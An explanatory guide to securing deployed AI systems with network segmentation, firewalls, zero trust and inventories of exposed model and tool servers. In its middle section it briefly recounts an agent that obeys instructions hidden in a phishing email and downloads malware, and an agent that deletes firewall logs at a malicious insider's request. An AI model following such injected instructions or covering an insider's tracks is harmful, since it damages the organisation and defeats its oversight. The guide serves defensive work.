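# Restricting network access to deployed AI systems with segmentation, firewalls, VPNs and software-defined perimeters

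## How traffic reaches an AI system and where it can be stopped

Restricting network access to an AI system means limiting which people, programs and machines can connect to it and which destinations it can reach. Operators have four main ways to do this. Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only listed traffic between them. A firewall permits or drops traffic according to rules. A virtual private network (VPN) connects a remote machine to a private network through an encrypted tunnel. A software-defined perimeter (SDP) keeps a service closed to each caller until a controller has authenticated and authorised that caller.

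These general network security controls also apply to AI because a deployed AI system is a set of programs on networked computers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, places AI within existing security practice for this reason. In its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any other software.

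An AI system differs in what an intruder can get from it. A model runs on expensive processors, so a stranger who can send it prompts can run their own work at the owner's expense. They can also exhaust the machine with "sponge" attacks, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe as deliberately using up computing power, memory or paid calls to other services. Data can leak, and a lot of it tends to be in one place: users' prompts, internal documents, and the API keys (secret strings that a program presents to use another service) for every connected tool. A thief can also copy the files that hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint government guidance, singles out the weights for protection because they embody the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into the model. Finally, a stranger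 who reaches the model's tools may be able to operate whatever they connect to, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment system.

### One request, from a laptop to a model and back

When an employee opens the company's chat assistant in a browser, the laptop first needs the assistant's IP address, the number network equipment uses to deliver data to a machine. The Domain Name System translates the assistant's name into an address, such as 10.0.2.15. Addresses that begin with 10 are private, which means that routers on the public internet do not carry traffic to them. Someone on the public internet therefore cannot reach a machine that has only a private address unless another device forwards traffic to it.

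One machine runs many programs, so the laptop must also give a port, a number that identifies one program on that machine. Encrypted web traffic uses port 443 by convention. A program that waits for connections on a port is called a listening service, and every listening service is a possible way in. Exposure also depends on which address the program listens on. A program that listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, accepts connections only from its own machine. If its owner changes that setting to 0.0.0.0, which can be a one-line edit to a configuration file, the program accepts connections from every network the machine has joined.

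The laptop now sends an opening packet to 10.0.2.15, port 443. A firewall along the route compares the packet's source address, destination address, protocol and port with a list of rules, then passes it on or discards it. Under a default-deny rule set, the firewall discards any packet that no rule explicitly allows. Network controls are useful because discarded packets never reach the program on the server, so someone whose packets are all discarded cannot directly exploit a missing password or an unpatched flaw there.

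If the packet gets through, the two machines set up TLS (Transport Layer Security), which encrypts what follows. The server presents a certificate, a file that ties a name to a cryptographic key and carries the signature of an authority the laptop already trusts. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key. Mutual TLS also requires the client to do both. Once encryption starts, a firewall along the path can still read addresses and ports, but not the question, unless the operator has set it up to decrypt traffic.

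In a well-run deployment, the program on port 443 is an AI gateway rather than the model itself. The gateway is a kind of proxy: it accepts the caller's connection and opens a second one to the real destination. It decrypts the request, checks the caller's credentials, applies limits and writes a log entry. It then connects to the inference server, the program that loads the model's weights and computes its answers, at an address such as 10.0.4.12, port 8000. Because the inference server receives all its traffic from the gateway's address, the firewall in front of it needs only one rule for users' requests, which admits the gateway. However, the inference server cannot distinguish between employees unless the gateway passes along their identities.

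The answer returns over the same two connections. Traffic that leaves a system is called egress. Most modern firewalls keep a record of open connections and let replies through, so an operator can forbid an inference server to open any outbound connections of its own while still letting it answer requests.

An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, so one question from the employee may set off a dozen more requests to databases, internal services and the open web. Each request has its own source, destination and port, and each should pass through a point where a rule can stop it.

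### The parts of a deployment and who administers them

A small deployment may run on one machine. A larger one usually has most of the parts below, and each must be reachable both for everyday traffic and for configuration and repair.

| Part | What it does | Everyday connections | Administrative access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Sends prompts from a browser, application or script | Opens connections to the gateway | Device management: updates, certificates, removal of lost machines |
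| AI gateway | Checks callers, applies limits, logs requests | Accepts clients; connects to inference servers or tools | Changing routes, credentials and limits |
| Inference server | Runs the model | Accepts the gateway; reads from the model store | Remote login or cluster control to load models and install updates |
| Model store | Holds the weight files | Accepts reads from inference servers | Write access for those who publish new model versions |
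| Vector database | Stores documents as lists of numbers, so that a program can find relevant passages | Accepts queries from the application or agent | Bulk imports, backups, account management |
| Agent runtime | Runs the agent's cycle of model calls and actions | Connects to the model, databases and tool servers | Deploying code, changing secrets and permissions |
| Tool server | Offers the agent functions, such as a database query | Accepts agents; connects to the systems behind the tools | Adding tools, changing the credentials they use |
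| Monitoring | Collects logs and measurements | Receives data from all the other parts | Setting alerts and retention; read access for investigators |

The last column is easy to neglect. Administrators usually connect through a different port from users, using a remote login service, a cluster's control interface or a web dashboard. An intruder who gets into one of these with a stolen password bypasses the gateway's checks. The intruder can also do more damage there, because an inference server's administrator can generally copy the model's weights, while a user only gets answers.

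Sometimes both kinds of access share a port. Ollama, a popular inference server, accepts prompts on the same port as commands to download or delete models. A proxy that reads each request can admit the prompts and block the commands, which a firewall rule based on port number cannot do.

Monitoring needs separate protection because an intruder has a reason to tamper with it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in enclaves that have no write access to logs. Agents must still generate records, so in practice a separate collector receives and stores them, and the agent cannot alter or delete the stored records.

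### Reachability, authorisation and content safety

People in this field use "access" to mean at least three things. Reachability concerns who can open a connection. Authorisation concerns what a caller may do once the system has authenticated them, that is, checked that they are who they claim to be. Content safety concerns whether the material in a request or answer will cause harm.

Network controls restrict which systems a user or device can reach, but they offer only coarse control over what it is authorised to do there. A firewall can block the marketing department's laptops from a tool server, but it cannot let them read a record while preventing them from deleting it if both requests go to the same port. A gateway or the tool server itself must enforce that distinction. Identity-aware controls, such as a software-defined perimeter, are more precise because they set which services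 each user can reach, but the service itself usually still has to control what the user does inside it. Rules about addresses and ports cannot detect unsafe content. A gateway may filter prompts based on their text, but the filter can misclassify text from an approved address as easily as text from any other.

Two scenarios in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance help to distinguish these. In one, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Authorisation failed, because the agent could delete logs, which patching does not require, and it did so for someone outside the privileged IT group. No network rule failed, since the insider was allowed to talk to the agent and the agent was allowed to reach the machines. Security engineers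 call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a caller with few privileges gets a program with many to act on their behalf.

In the other, an attacker uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in a phishing email, and an agent that monitors the mailbox follows them and downloads malware. The email came by a permitted route and reading email was the agent's job, so the problem was the email's content. There is a large literature on attacks on models themselves. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft (Hamin, 2026), classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur.

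Network controls can still help against prompt injection. In the second scenario, a firewall that blocks the agent's connection to the address hosting the malware stops the download, even though nothing on the network recognised the email as hostile. Restricting who can connect to a service also limits the damage when authentication fails, because a stolen API key is much less useful to a thief who cannot reach the service that accepts it. But if the thief already controls a permitted client, or the malware is on a site the agent is allowed to visit, the network rules will let the traffic through.

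### From a guarded boundary to zero trust

For a long time, organisations usually stopped traffic at the edge of their networks. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, trace this arrangement to the late 1980s and 1990s, when companies connected thousands of varied machines to the internet. Securing every machine was impractical, so they relied on a firewall at the boundary, which was at least manageable. As early as 1990, Bill Cheswick, who built such a gateway at AT&T, described the result as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". An intruder who got past the firewall could move from one compromised machine to others on the same network, known as lateral movement, with little to stop them.

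The best-known challenge to the network perimeter came from the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs. They began meeting informally in the summer of 2003, and Howells, in *World without frontiers*, dates the group's official founding to January 2004. Paul Simmonds, one of the founders, told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s AstraZeneca had 137,000 active IP addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. Business partners needed to get in and employees needed to get out, and every exception made another hole. In its "commandments", the Jericho Forum (2007) held that the loss of the perimeter was inevitable and that central protection was becoming less effective. The group closed in 2013, when Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced that it had accomplished its mission.

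The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the first software-defined perimeter (SDP) specification in April 2014 as one answer to leaky network boundaries. The draft *Software-Defined Perimeter (SDP) Specification 2.0* (2021) credits the Jericho Forum with many of the same ideas. It also credits classified US government networks in which users had to authenticate at a gateway before they could see any server behind it. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had already coined "zero trust" for the broader principle that a machine's place on a network does not entitle it to access, so each request needs authorisation.

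NIST published the standard formulation of the principle in August 2020 in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020; NIST SP 800-207). Its model assumes that an attacker is already inside the network and places two components between a resource and a "subject" (a user, application or device that requests access). The first, the policy decision point, determines whether to grant access. Within it, a policy engine makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator carries it out by sending commands to the second component, the policy enforcement point, which enables, monitors and eventually ends the connection. In the laptop example, the AI gateway is an enforcement point, while the decision might come from the company's identity service, which could take into account the employee's role, the state of the laptop and the time of day.

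Rose and colleagues call the area behind the enforcement point the implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is treated as trusted. The enforcement point cannot control what happens inside the zone, so the zone should be as small as possible. If an AI deployment's inference server, vector database and tool servers share one open network behind a single gateway, an attacker who takes over the weakest of them can try to break into the others, however strict the gateway is.

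Zero trust supplements the firewall rather than replacing it. Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run a mixture of the old model and the new. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), written after a presidential order had made zero trust architecture mandatory for US federal agencies, still describes the approach as augmenting perimeter-based security. The NIST tenets apply to work within an organisation or with its partners, but not to anonymous members of the public. A company that offers a public chatbot cannot require every visitor to use a managed laptop, though it can apply the tenets in full to everything behind the chatbot.

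Real systems are also messier than NIST's diagram, which shows a single decision point. In Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust*, an article on NIST's later implementation guide, Brian Soby of the security company AppOmni points out that business applications often set and enforce their own access rules. Soby says attackers have caused breaches by bypassing the official checkpoint and going directly to one of these applications. AppOmni sells protection for such applications, but the point holds for AI deployments, where the gateway, the vector database and each tool server may all keep separate lists of accounts. If an operator tightens the gateway but overlooks a database password, an attacker could still get in through the database.

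NIST is working out how zero trust should apply to AI. Its draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing the security risks of AI, drew more than 1,400 comments, and some commenters asked for more on segmentation and on trust boundaries between AI components. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposes adding this material to the relevant parts of the profile, on the assumption that no user, device, model or automated agent is trustworthy by default. Agents fit the 2020 model because its "subjects" already included software. An agent is a resource when an employee calls it and a subject when it calls a tool, so each call needs a separate access decision.

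## Finding which AI endpoints can be reached

Operators can only write access rules for services they know about, so they need an inventory of their AI endpoints and of who can connect to each one. Building this inventory is difficult because employees can now set up AI applications without telling the IT department. In *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026), Zakir Durumeric, chief executive of the internet-scanning company Censys, says companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before this began.

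### Services that listen on every interface

A common cause of exposure is a program that listens on 0.0.0.0 when 127.0.0.1 would be enough. Ollama, which uses port 11434, listens only on 127.0.0.1 by default. Setting the environment variable `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0 lets the owner use the model from another computer, but it also lets anyone else who can reach that port use it.

*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Ollama does not require callers to log in. Strangers who can reach a server can therefore use its model-management commands as well as send prompts.

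Sources disagree about whether Ollama is publicly accessible by default. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, say it is, while Cornelißen cites Ollama's documentation, which gives the default address as 127.0.0.1. The installation method probably explains some of the disagreement. Ollama's official Docker image, a ready-made package that runs in an isolated container, sets the listening address to 0.0.0.0 inside the container, and the standard command for starting it opens port 11434 on all of the host's interfaces. An owner who follows those instructions may therefore expose the service without changing a listening address.

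Whether the internet can reach a service listening on 0.0.0.0 depends on the machine's address and the router or firewall in front of it. A home router normally discards unsolicited incoming connections, whereas a rented cloud machine with a public address and a permissive firewall rule accepts them. IPv6, the newer addressing system, needs a separate check because it usually gives each device an address that the whole internet can route to, so only a firewall blocks outside connections. If another machine needs the model, the owner can have the server listen on a single private address, such as 10.0.4.12, and write a firewall rule that allows connections only from that machine.

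### Taking the inventory

The operator first lists the TCP ports on which programs are listening on each machine. On Linux, `ss -ltnp` prints each port with its address and the program's name. `netstat -abno` does much the same on Windows. Other machines usually cannot reach a service on 127.0.0.1 unless a proxy or tunnel on the service's own machine forwards traffic to it. The operator checks containers separately with `docker ps`, which shows the container ports that the host has opened.

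A search for reachable AI endpoints should cover more than inference servers. Sabin reports that in July 2026 Censys counted nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI-related products, up from about 164,000 in October 2025. The most common was n8n, a platform that links AI agents to other applications, with nearly 114,000 installations. Censys also found more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their personal accounts. A search for port 11434 alone would miss most of this software. A system's inclusion in these counts does not mean that an attacker could break into it.

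Next, the operator compares the list of services with the firewall rules, including those that a cloud provider applies outside the machine. A source of 0.0.0.0/0 means any IPv4 address, and ::/0 means any IPv6 address. If a service listens on all interfaces and a rule allows traffic to it from either source, it is almost certainly public. On Linux, Docker writes its own firewall rules, so a port it opens may be reachable even if the common firewall tool ufw is set to block it.

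Some exposed services appear in no firewall rule. A tunnelling program can make an outbound connection to a relay, which then passes requests from the internet back through that connection. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) describes a server that apparently ran on a personal laptop, was publicly reachable through an endpoint of the VPN service Tailscale, and offered a full command line. Services on hosting platforms can also be missing from the rules. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that platforms such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces give each deployment a public hostname and do not require authentication at the platform level. To find these deployments, the operator has to check domain records, cloud accounts and perhaps the company's bills.

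The operator then scans the organisation's addresses from a machine outside its network. This tests the combined effect of every rule on the path, including any that the operator has misread. The scan should cover all 65,535 TCP ports, because *Ollama Drama* (Censys, 2025) found more than a quarter of Ollama instances on ports other than 11434. It should also try hostnames, because 38.5% of the tool servers in a later Censys survey responded only to requests that gave the right hostname. Certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that authorities issue, can reveal hostnames that the organisation has forgotten. The operator should scan only systems that the organisation owns or has permission to test.

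A second scan from inside the company, for example from an ordinary office laptop, shows what an intruder or a dishonest employee could reach. Cruz warns in *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?* that an open tool server on an internal network is still useful to both.

Finally, the operator checks whether each reachable service requires credentials. An open port does not identify the program behind it, so *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) checks first whether the port responds, then whether the program there is a model tool, and only then whether an exposed model service is available. With Ollama, the operator can request `/api/tags` without credentials. If the reply lists models, the service is open to anyone who can reach it.

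Tool servers need a slightly different test. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A client opens with an `initialize` message, and the server answers with its protocol version and capabilities. The client can then send `tools/list` to get the name and description of every tool. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* explains that a server may show this list to everyone but still refuse to run any of the tools for an anonymous caller. To check their own servers, operators can call a harmless read-only tool without credentials.

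For an imaginary company, four entries in the finished inventory might look like this:

| Service | Listens on | Who the rules admit | Scan from outside | Request without credentials | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gateway | 10.0.2.15, port 443 | Staff on the company VPN | No reply | Refused | Keep |
| Inference server | 10.0.4.12, port 8000 | The gateway | No reply | Lists models | Keep the rule; require a key as well |
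| Ollama on a developer's cloud machine | 0.0.0.0, port 11434 | Any address | Open | Lists models | Remove the rule, change the address to 127.0.0.1, look for signs of use |
| Tool server on a hosting platform | The platform's public hostname | Anyone | Open | Lists tools, refuses to run them | Find the owner and ask whether it must be public |

Nobody on the internet can reach the inference server directly, but it would respond to requests from any intruder who took control of a machine that can reach it.

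### Exposed model servers

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys to track Ollama servers on the public internet for 293 days. Its January 2026 report, *Silent Brothers*, records 7.23 million observations of 175,108 unique hosts in 130 countries. Most hosts appeared only briefly. About 36% appeared only once and produced less than 1% of the observations, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times produced nearly 76%.

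That 13% comes to about 23,000 machines, and SentinelLABS places most of the security risk among them. This seems right, because an attacker who wants free computing power needs a server that stays online. About 5,000 hosts were particularly attractive, with average uptime of 87% and a wide range of capabilities.

A scan of company addresses will not find a model that an employee runs on a home computer, even if the employee gives it company documents. By one classification, 56% of the hosts in the study were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband.

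More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. In Ollama, the "tools" label means that a model can write a structured request for a function, such as a database lookup, which the application that called the model must then carry out. SentinelLABS describes these hosts as systems that can run code and contact other software, but that is probably too strong, because the label does not prove that the server is connected to a database or can execute anything on the owner's behalf. A stranger who finds such a server can still use its model in their own agent. The danger is much greater where the exposed endpoint belongs to an application that runs the functions.

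Strangers use these servers. Cornelißen describes a scan on 10 November 2026 in which the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers and examined their model lists. The lists on 4,209 servers (54.8%) showed signs of outside access. On 3,091 servers, these signs included marker entries with names such as `zzvitals-beacon`, some of which contained the server's own IP address. On 1,817, someone had loaded models from a bare IP address and port instead of a named library, the normal source.

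An operator who finds an exposed Ollama server should therefore check its model list for names that nobody in the organisation recognises. A list with no unfamiliar names is only weak evidence that outsiders haven't used the server, because they could have sent prompts to an existing model without changing the list.

### Exposed tool servers

Knostic, a security company, made one of the first counts of MCP servers in July 2025. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes how the team wrote more than 100 filters for Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services. The filters matched phrases from the protocol, common paths such as `/mcp` and the headers of popular web server software, and they found 1,862 servers. The team then manually sent `tools/list` requests to a sample of 119, and all 119 listed their tools without authentication. Knostic did not test the other 1,743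 servers this way.

Bitsight, which rates companies' security, reported roughly 1,000 exposed MCP servers in December 2025. Cruz writes that Bitsight's scanner has identified hundreds of millions of web endpoints, too many to test one by one, so the team listed likely candidates using hostnames that contained "mcp" and headers typical of MCP servers. It sent an `initialize` message to three paths on each candidate, `/mcp`, `/sse` and the root, and removed false positives. Bitsight counted only servers that then returned their list of tools without authorisation, which makes its figure lower but easier to interpret than Knostic's. The search would have missed a server on an unusual path.

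Censys started scanning for MCP services on 24 April 2026. Four days later it had found 12,520 services, on 8,758 IP addresses, that completed the protocol's handshake without credentials. By 6 May the total was over 21,000. It rose by more than two thirds in those eight days mostly because the new scanner had covered more of the internet, though MCP use was also growing.

Of the 12,520 services, 1,056 advertised direct access to databases and 687 advertised control of a computer system. About 90 had tools with names like `run_command`. Censys read the descriptions but did not call the tools, so it could not tell how many would work. Some of the services were probably test installations or needed a further password.

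Wiz, a cloud security company, tested exposed MCP servers by calling their tools, avoiding any that might change or delete data. It found MCP in 80% of cloud environments, and about one in six of those environments exposed at least one server to the internet. Roughly 70% of the exposed servers gave an anonymous caller the full list of tools, about 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind the server. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance without requiring a login. Surveys that stop at the list of tools can therefore overstate how many servers expose sensitive systems, but 10% is still a lot because MCP servers often store passwords to the systems behind them.

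### Why the totals differ

The largest figures tend to be cumulative. SentinelLABS's count of 175,108 hosts includes every machine that appeared during 293 days. Its 7.23 million observations average about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each host roughly once a day, about 24,700 hosts were online at a given time, which is close to the 21,100 that Censys found in a single day in September 2025.

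Changing addresses inflate a cumulative total further. Many home internet providers give customers a new IP address from time to time, and a scanner that identifies hosts by address will count the same computer again. Services also come and go quickly. Padilla searched for MCP servers four times in July 2026, using eleven sources that included certificate logs, software registries and search engines, and confirmed 640 in all. Of the 464 that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not respond three days later. Padilla attributes this to short-lived deployments on shared hosting platforms, but some servers may just have timed out, since the scanner gave up on a connection after ten seconds.

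Scans for exposed AI endpoints can count many decoys as real servers. Security researchers set up these decoys, called honeypots, to look like exposed services so they can study attackers. In its 2025 Ollama survey, Censys found that more than half of the hosts were on one Amazon network, where over 70% of them ran 49 or more services each. No host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, ran more than 26. Censys judged many of the Amazon machines to be decoys and removed every host with more than 45 services, which cut the total from 21,100 to about 10,600. Bitsight found more than 1,100 apparent MCP decoys, more than the number of real servers it reported. A cutoff like Censys's is a rule of thumb that will keep some decoys that run few services and discard some real servers that run many.

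Coverage also varies a great deal. TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reports that the security group Cisco Talos found about 1,100 Ollama servers in a quick Shodan search. Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, a similar engine, in April 2025 and found 155,423, out of 320,102 services across 15 kinds of software. However, many entries in a search engine can lead to the same machine. Under one domain, apparently a sushi restaurant's, Hou and colleagues found 6,206 entries that led to just two IP addresses. They took this as a sign of automated hosting from a template, but a decoy network could look much the same.

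Perhaps the most important distinction is between services a stranger can reach and services a stranger can use. When Censys sent two simple questions to the 10,600 Ollama hosts that remained after its filtering, only about 1,500 answered at least one. Hou and colleagues sent requests without credentials to samples of each kind of software, and 80% of the Ollama services responded, compared with under 3% for vLLM, another inference server. Among the Ollama services, about 75% responded to a request to list models, 57% to a request for text and 28% to a request to delete a model.

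In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 28,715 candidate tool servers from FOFA and Shodan, sent each one an MCP handshake and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive. Of the 7,973 reachable servers, 40.55% exposed their tools without any authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access to an account.

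Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and home or office addresses. Even if most open servers are harmless, operators can't assume that theirs are without checking.

Headline percentages about authentication also need care, because a server that lacks one form of authentication may use another. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested in depth lacked OAuth, but many of those could have used an API key. In the one scan for which Padilla published the figure, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, offered tools without any credential. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and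 that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. A web application without such a gate can still have its own login page, so the other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone.

Nobody can say very precisely how many AI systems are exposed, but the evidence indicates that thousands of model servers and thousands of tool servers accept requests from anyone on the internet without a password. An organisation can learn far more about its risk from an inventory of its own addresses than from any global total.

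### How often to repeat the inventory

In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (6 July 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre advises governments, critical infrastructure providers and large enterprises to identify all of their internet-facing services every day and remove those they do not need. It also advises them to work towards removing or replacing any service that its vendor no longer supports, and to monitor it more closely in the meantime. The advice covers all internet-facing services, including those that do not involve AI. The checks are daily because attackers may now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within hours and to target many victims at once.

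Recent evidence from decoys suggests that attackers can find an exposed model server in less than a day. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 fake model servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. The first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 IP addresses. Most of the visitors were cataloguing the servers. Roughly three quarters of the requests were for information such as lists of models and version numbers, and only about 6% of the addresses asked a model to generate anything.

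If a developer opens a port just after the morning scan, an outsider could therefore find it before the next scan. Daily scanning still limits how long such a mistake lasts, and operators can catch some mistakes sooner with an automatic alert whenever someone adds a public address or a firewall rule that admits the whole internet. They can also have the scanner report only what has changed since the previous day, so that a new service stands out and someone has to explain why it is there.

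## Dividing the network and listing the permitted traffic

An inventory shows which AI services exist and who can reach them today. The operator then has to decide which components need to communicate and block all other traffic, so that an intruder on one machine cannot move freely to the others.

NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) describes macrosegmentation and microsegmentation. Macrosegmentation separates large parts of the network, for example by keeping someone in the IT department out of the accounting department's part. Microsegmentation also keeps colleagues within a department out of each other's resources unless their work requires access. In an AI deployment, macrosegmentation might separate the AI system from the office network, and production from development. Microsegmentation would then separate the gateway, the inference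 server and each tool server from one another.

### Grouping components into segments

Two components can usually share a segment if they need to communicate with the same peers and losing one would be about as bad as losing the other. Several inference servers that run the same model for the same users meet both conditions. The model store belongs in a separate segment, even though the inference servers are its main users, because it holds the master copies of the weights and needs to accept far fewer connections.

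An agent runtime should have its own segment because it carries out actions that a model chose, possibly after the model read hostile text. Tool servers share a function but may need several segments, because an intruder can do much more harm with one that issues refunds than with one that searches public documentation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026) increases the depth of an agent's segmentation with its autonomy, the power of its tools, the sensitivity of its data and the difficulty of reversing its actions.

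Every segment tends to need shared services such as DNS, backups, software updates and monitoring, so administrators often make these services reachable from everywhere. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that an attacker who takes over one of them can use it to move between segments. It recommends giving shared services their own identities, narrow allowlists and separate administrative paths.

The right number of segments depends partly on how many rules the operator can maintain. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust, Part One* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that small segments leave an intruder fewer places to go but are hard to develop and maintain, while large ones are easier to manage but need more monitoring and other protection inside them. A team of three with one inference server would probably do better with five segments it understands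 than with thirty it does not. For an organisation that can do only one thing quickly, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests default deny between broad zones.

Operators often give each segment its own subnet, a continuous range of addresses. In the earlier example, the gateway was at 10.0.2.15 and the inference server at 10.0.4.12. The operator could reserve 10.0.2.0/24, the 256 addresses from 10.0.2.0 to 10.0.2.255, for gateways and 10.0.4.0/24 for inference servers. A rule between the two ranges covers servers that the operator adds later, but it also covers anything that someone puts in either range by mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore prefers rules based on roles and verified identities where the equipment supports them.

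### Recording traffic and writing the list

CISA divides the work into four phases: choose what to segment, find out what it depends on, decide on the rules, and deploy them. An organisation repeats the phases for one application or environment at a time. CISA suggests that beginners might start with whatever is easiest to move and turn to the most critical systems once they have some experience.

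The operator finds dependencies by recording real traffic. Firewalls, cloud platforms and operating systems can produce flow logs, which list the source, destination, port, time and volume of each connection but not its contents. The recording should run long enough to catch rare events, such as a monthly backup, a certificate renewal or the loading of a new model version. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) also puts data flow mapping in its first phase, before any enforcement work.

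A recording shows what the machines do, which may differ from what they should do. If a developer has been copying customer records to a test server every night, or an intruder is already inside, the logs will include those connections alongside legitimate ones. An operator who turned the whole recording into rules would permanently allow them all. Each flow therefore needs an owner who can explain it, and the Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping a list of flows that nobody recognises or owns. NSA advises consulting data owners as well as network teams.

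Even well-resourced organisations find the preparation difficult. The US Government Accountability Office's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026) assessed the plans of 22 civilian agencies and found that 17 had not fully addressed the federal guidance on zero trust. Several of its 40 recommendations are for a department to finish identifying the people and programs that use its computing environment. Officials blamed limited staff and money, among other things.

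The operator can then write down the permitted flows. A useful entry gives the source, destination, protocol and port, the reason for the connection, who is responsible for it and when it will be reviewed. For example, an entry might allow the gateway to connect to the inference server on TCP port 8000 to answer users' prompts, with the platform team responsible and a review due in March. Without the reason, a later administrator cannot tell whether the rule is still needed and will usually leave it in place to be safe.

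### Eight components and 56 possible connections

A small deployment shows how many possible connections such a list can remove. It has eight components: a client, an AI gateway, an agent runtime, an inference server, a tool server, a vector database, a model store and a monitoring system. Each could open connections to the other seven, giving 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs. The order matters because a rule that lets the gateway connect to the inference server does not let the inference server connect to the gateway, although the server can still reply over connections the gateway has opened.

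The deployment needs 11 of these pairs, and default deny blocks the other 45. In the table, "in steps" counts the components that an intruder could reach by taking over one component after another.

| Component | May open connections to | Can reach directly | Can reach in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Gateway | 1 | 7 |
| AI gateway | Inference server, agent runtime, monitoring | 3 | 6 |
| Agent runtime | Gateway, tool server, monitoring | 3 | 6 |
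| Inference server | Model store, monitoring | 2 | 2 |
| Tool server | Vector database, monitoring | 2 | 2 |
| Vector database | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Model store | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent runtime connects to the gateway rather than the inference server, so the agent's requests to the model go through the same checks as all other requests.

On an undivided network, an intruder who took over the tool server could try to break into all seven other components. Under these rules, the intruder can connect only to the vector database and monitoring. Neither of those can open a connection to anything else, so the intruder cannot reach the model store and its weights.

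An intruder who controls the gateway can directly reach the inference server, the agent runtime and monitoring. From the inference server, the intruder could go on to the model store, and from the agent runtime to the tool server and then the vector database. Those six are all the other components except the client. The rules still help, because the intruder has to break into several machines in turn and may set off an alarm on the way. But they do not confine the intruder to the gateway, so it needs the fastest patching and the closest monitoring.

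The figures for steps are a worst case because they assume that the intruder can take over every component they reach. On that assumption, 23 of the 56 pairs remain open to an intruder, compared with 11 direct connections. An operator who counts only the blocked pairs will therefore overestimate the protection.

Small changes to the list can have large effects. If someone adds a temporary rule that lets the tool server connect to the gateway, an intruder on the tool server can reach six components instead of two by moving from one to the next. Some monitoring systems collect measurements by connecting to each machine rather than having the machines send them. Reversing the four monitoring connections to work this way leaves the total at 11, but an intruder who takes over monitoring can then reach six components, up from none.

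The example leaves out DNS and administration. Almost every component would need to query a DNS server, and attackers can hide stolen data in these queries, so the Cloud Security Alliance recommends restricting which DNS servers each segment may use and logging the queries. An administrator's machine that can log in to all eight components would add eight pairs. Anyone who took over that machine could reach the whole deployment directly, so none of the eight components should be able to open a connection to it. The vector database and model store would probably also send logs to monitoring, which adds two pairs but gives an intruder no route beyond monitoring.

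### Choosing where to enforce the rules

Several kinds of equipment and software can enforce the same list of 11 flows. CISA expects most organisations to combine these tools, and advises them to ask how an adversary could bypass each one so that they can block or at least monitor that route. Many of the failures below produce no error message.

| Enforcement point | What it can match | How it can fail silently |
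|---|---|---|
| Subnet firewall | Addresses, protocols and ports; some products also recognise applications | Traffic between machines in the same subnet never passes through it |
| Cloud security group | Address ranges, protocols and ports; on some clouds, membership of another group | A second group or a provider's default rule admits traffic that the operator meant to block |
| Host firewall | Addresses and ports; often the local program or user account | A new machine may lack it, and an intruder with administrator rights can switch it off |
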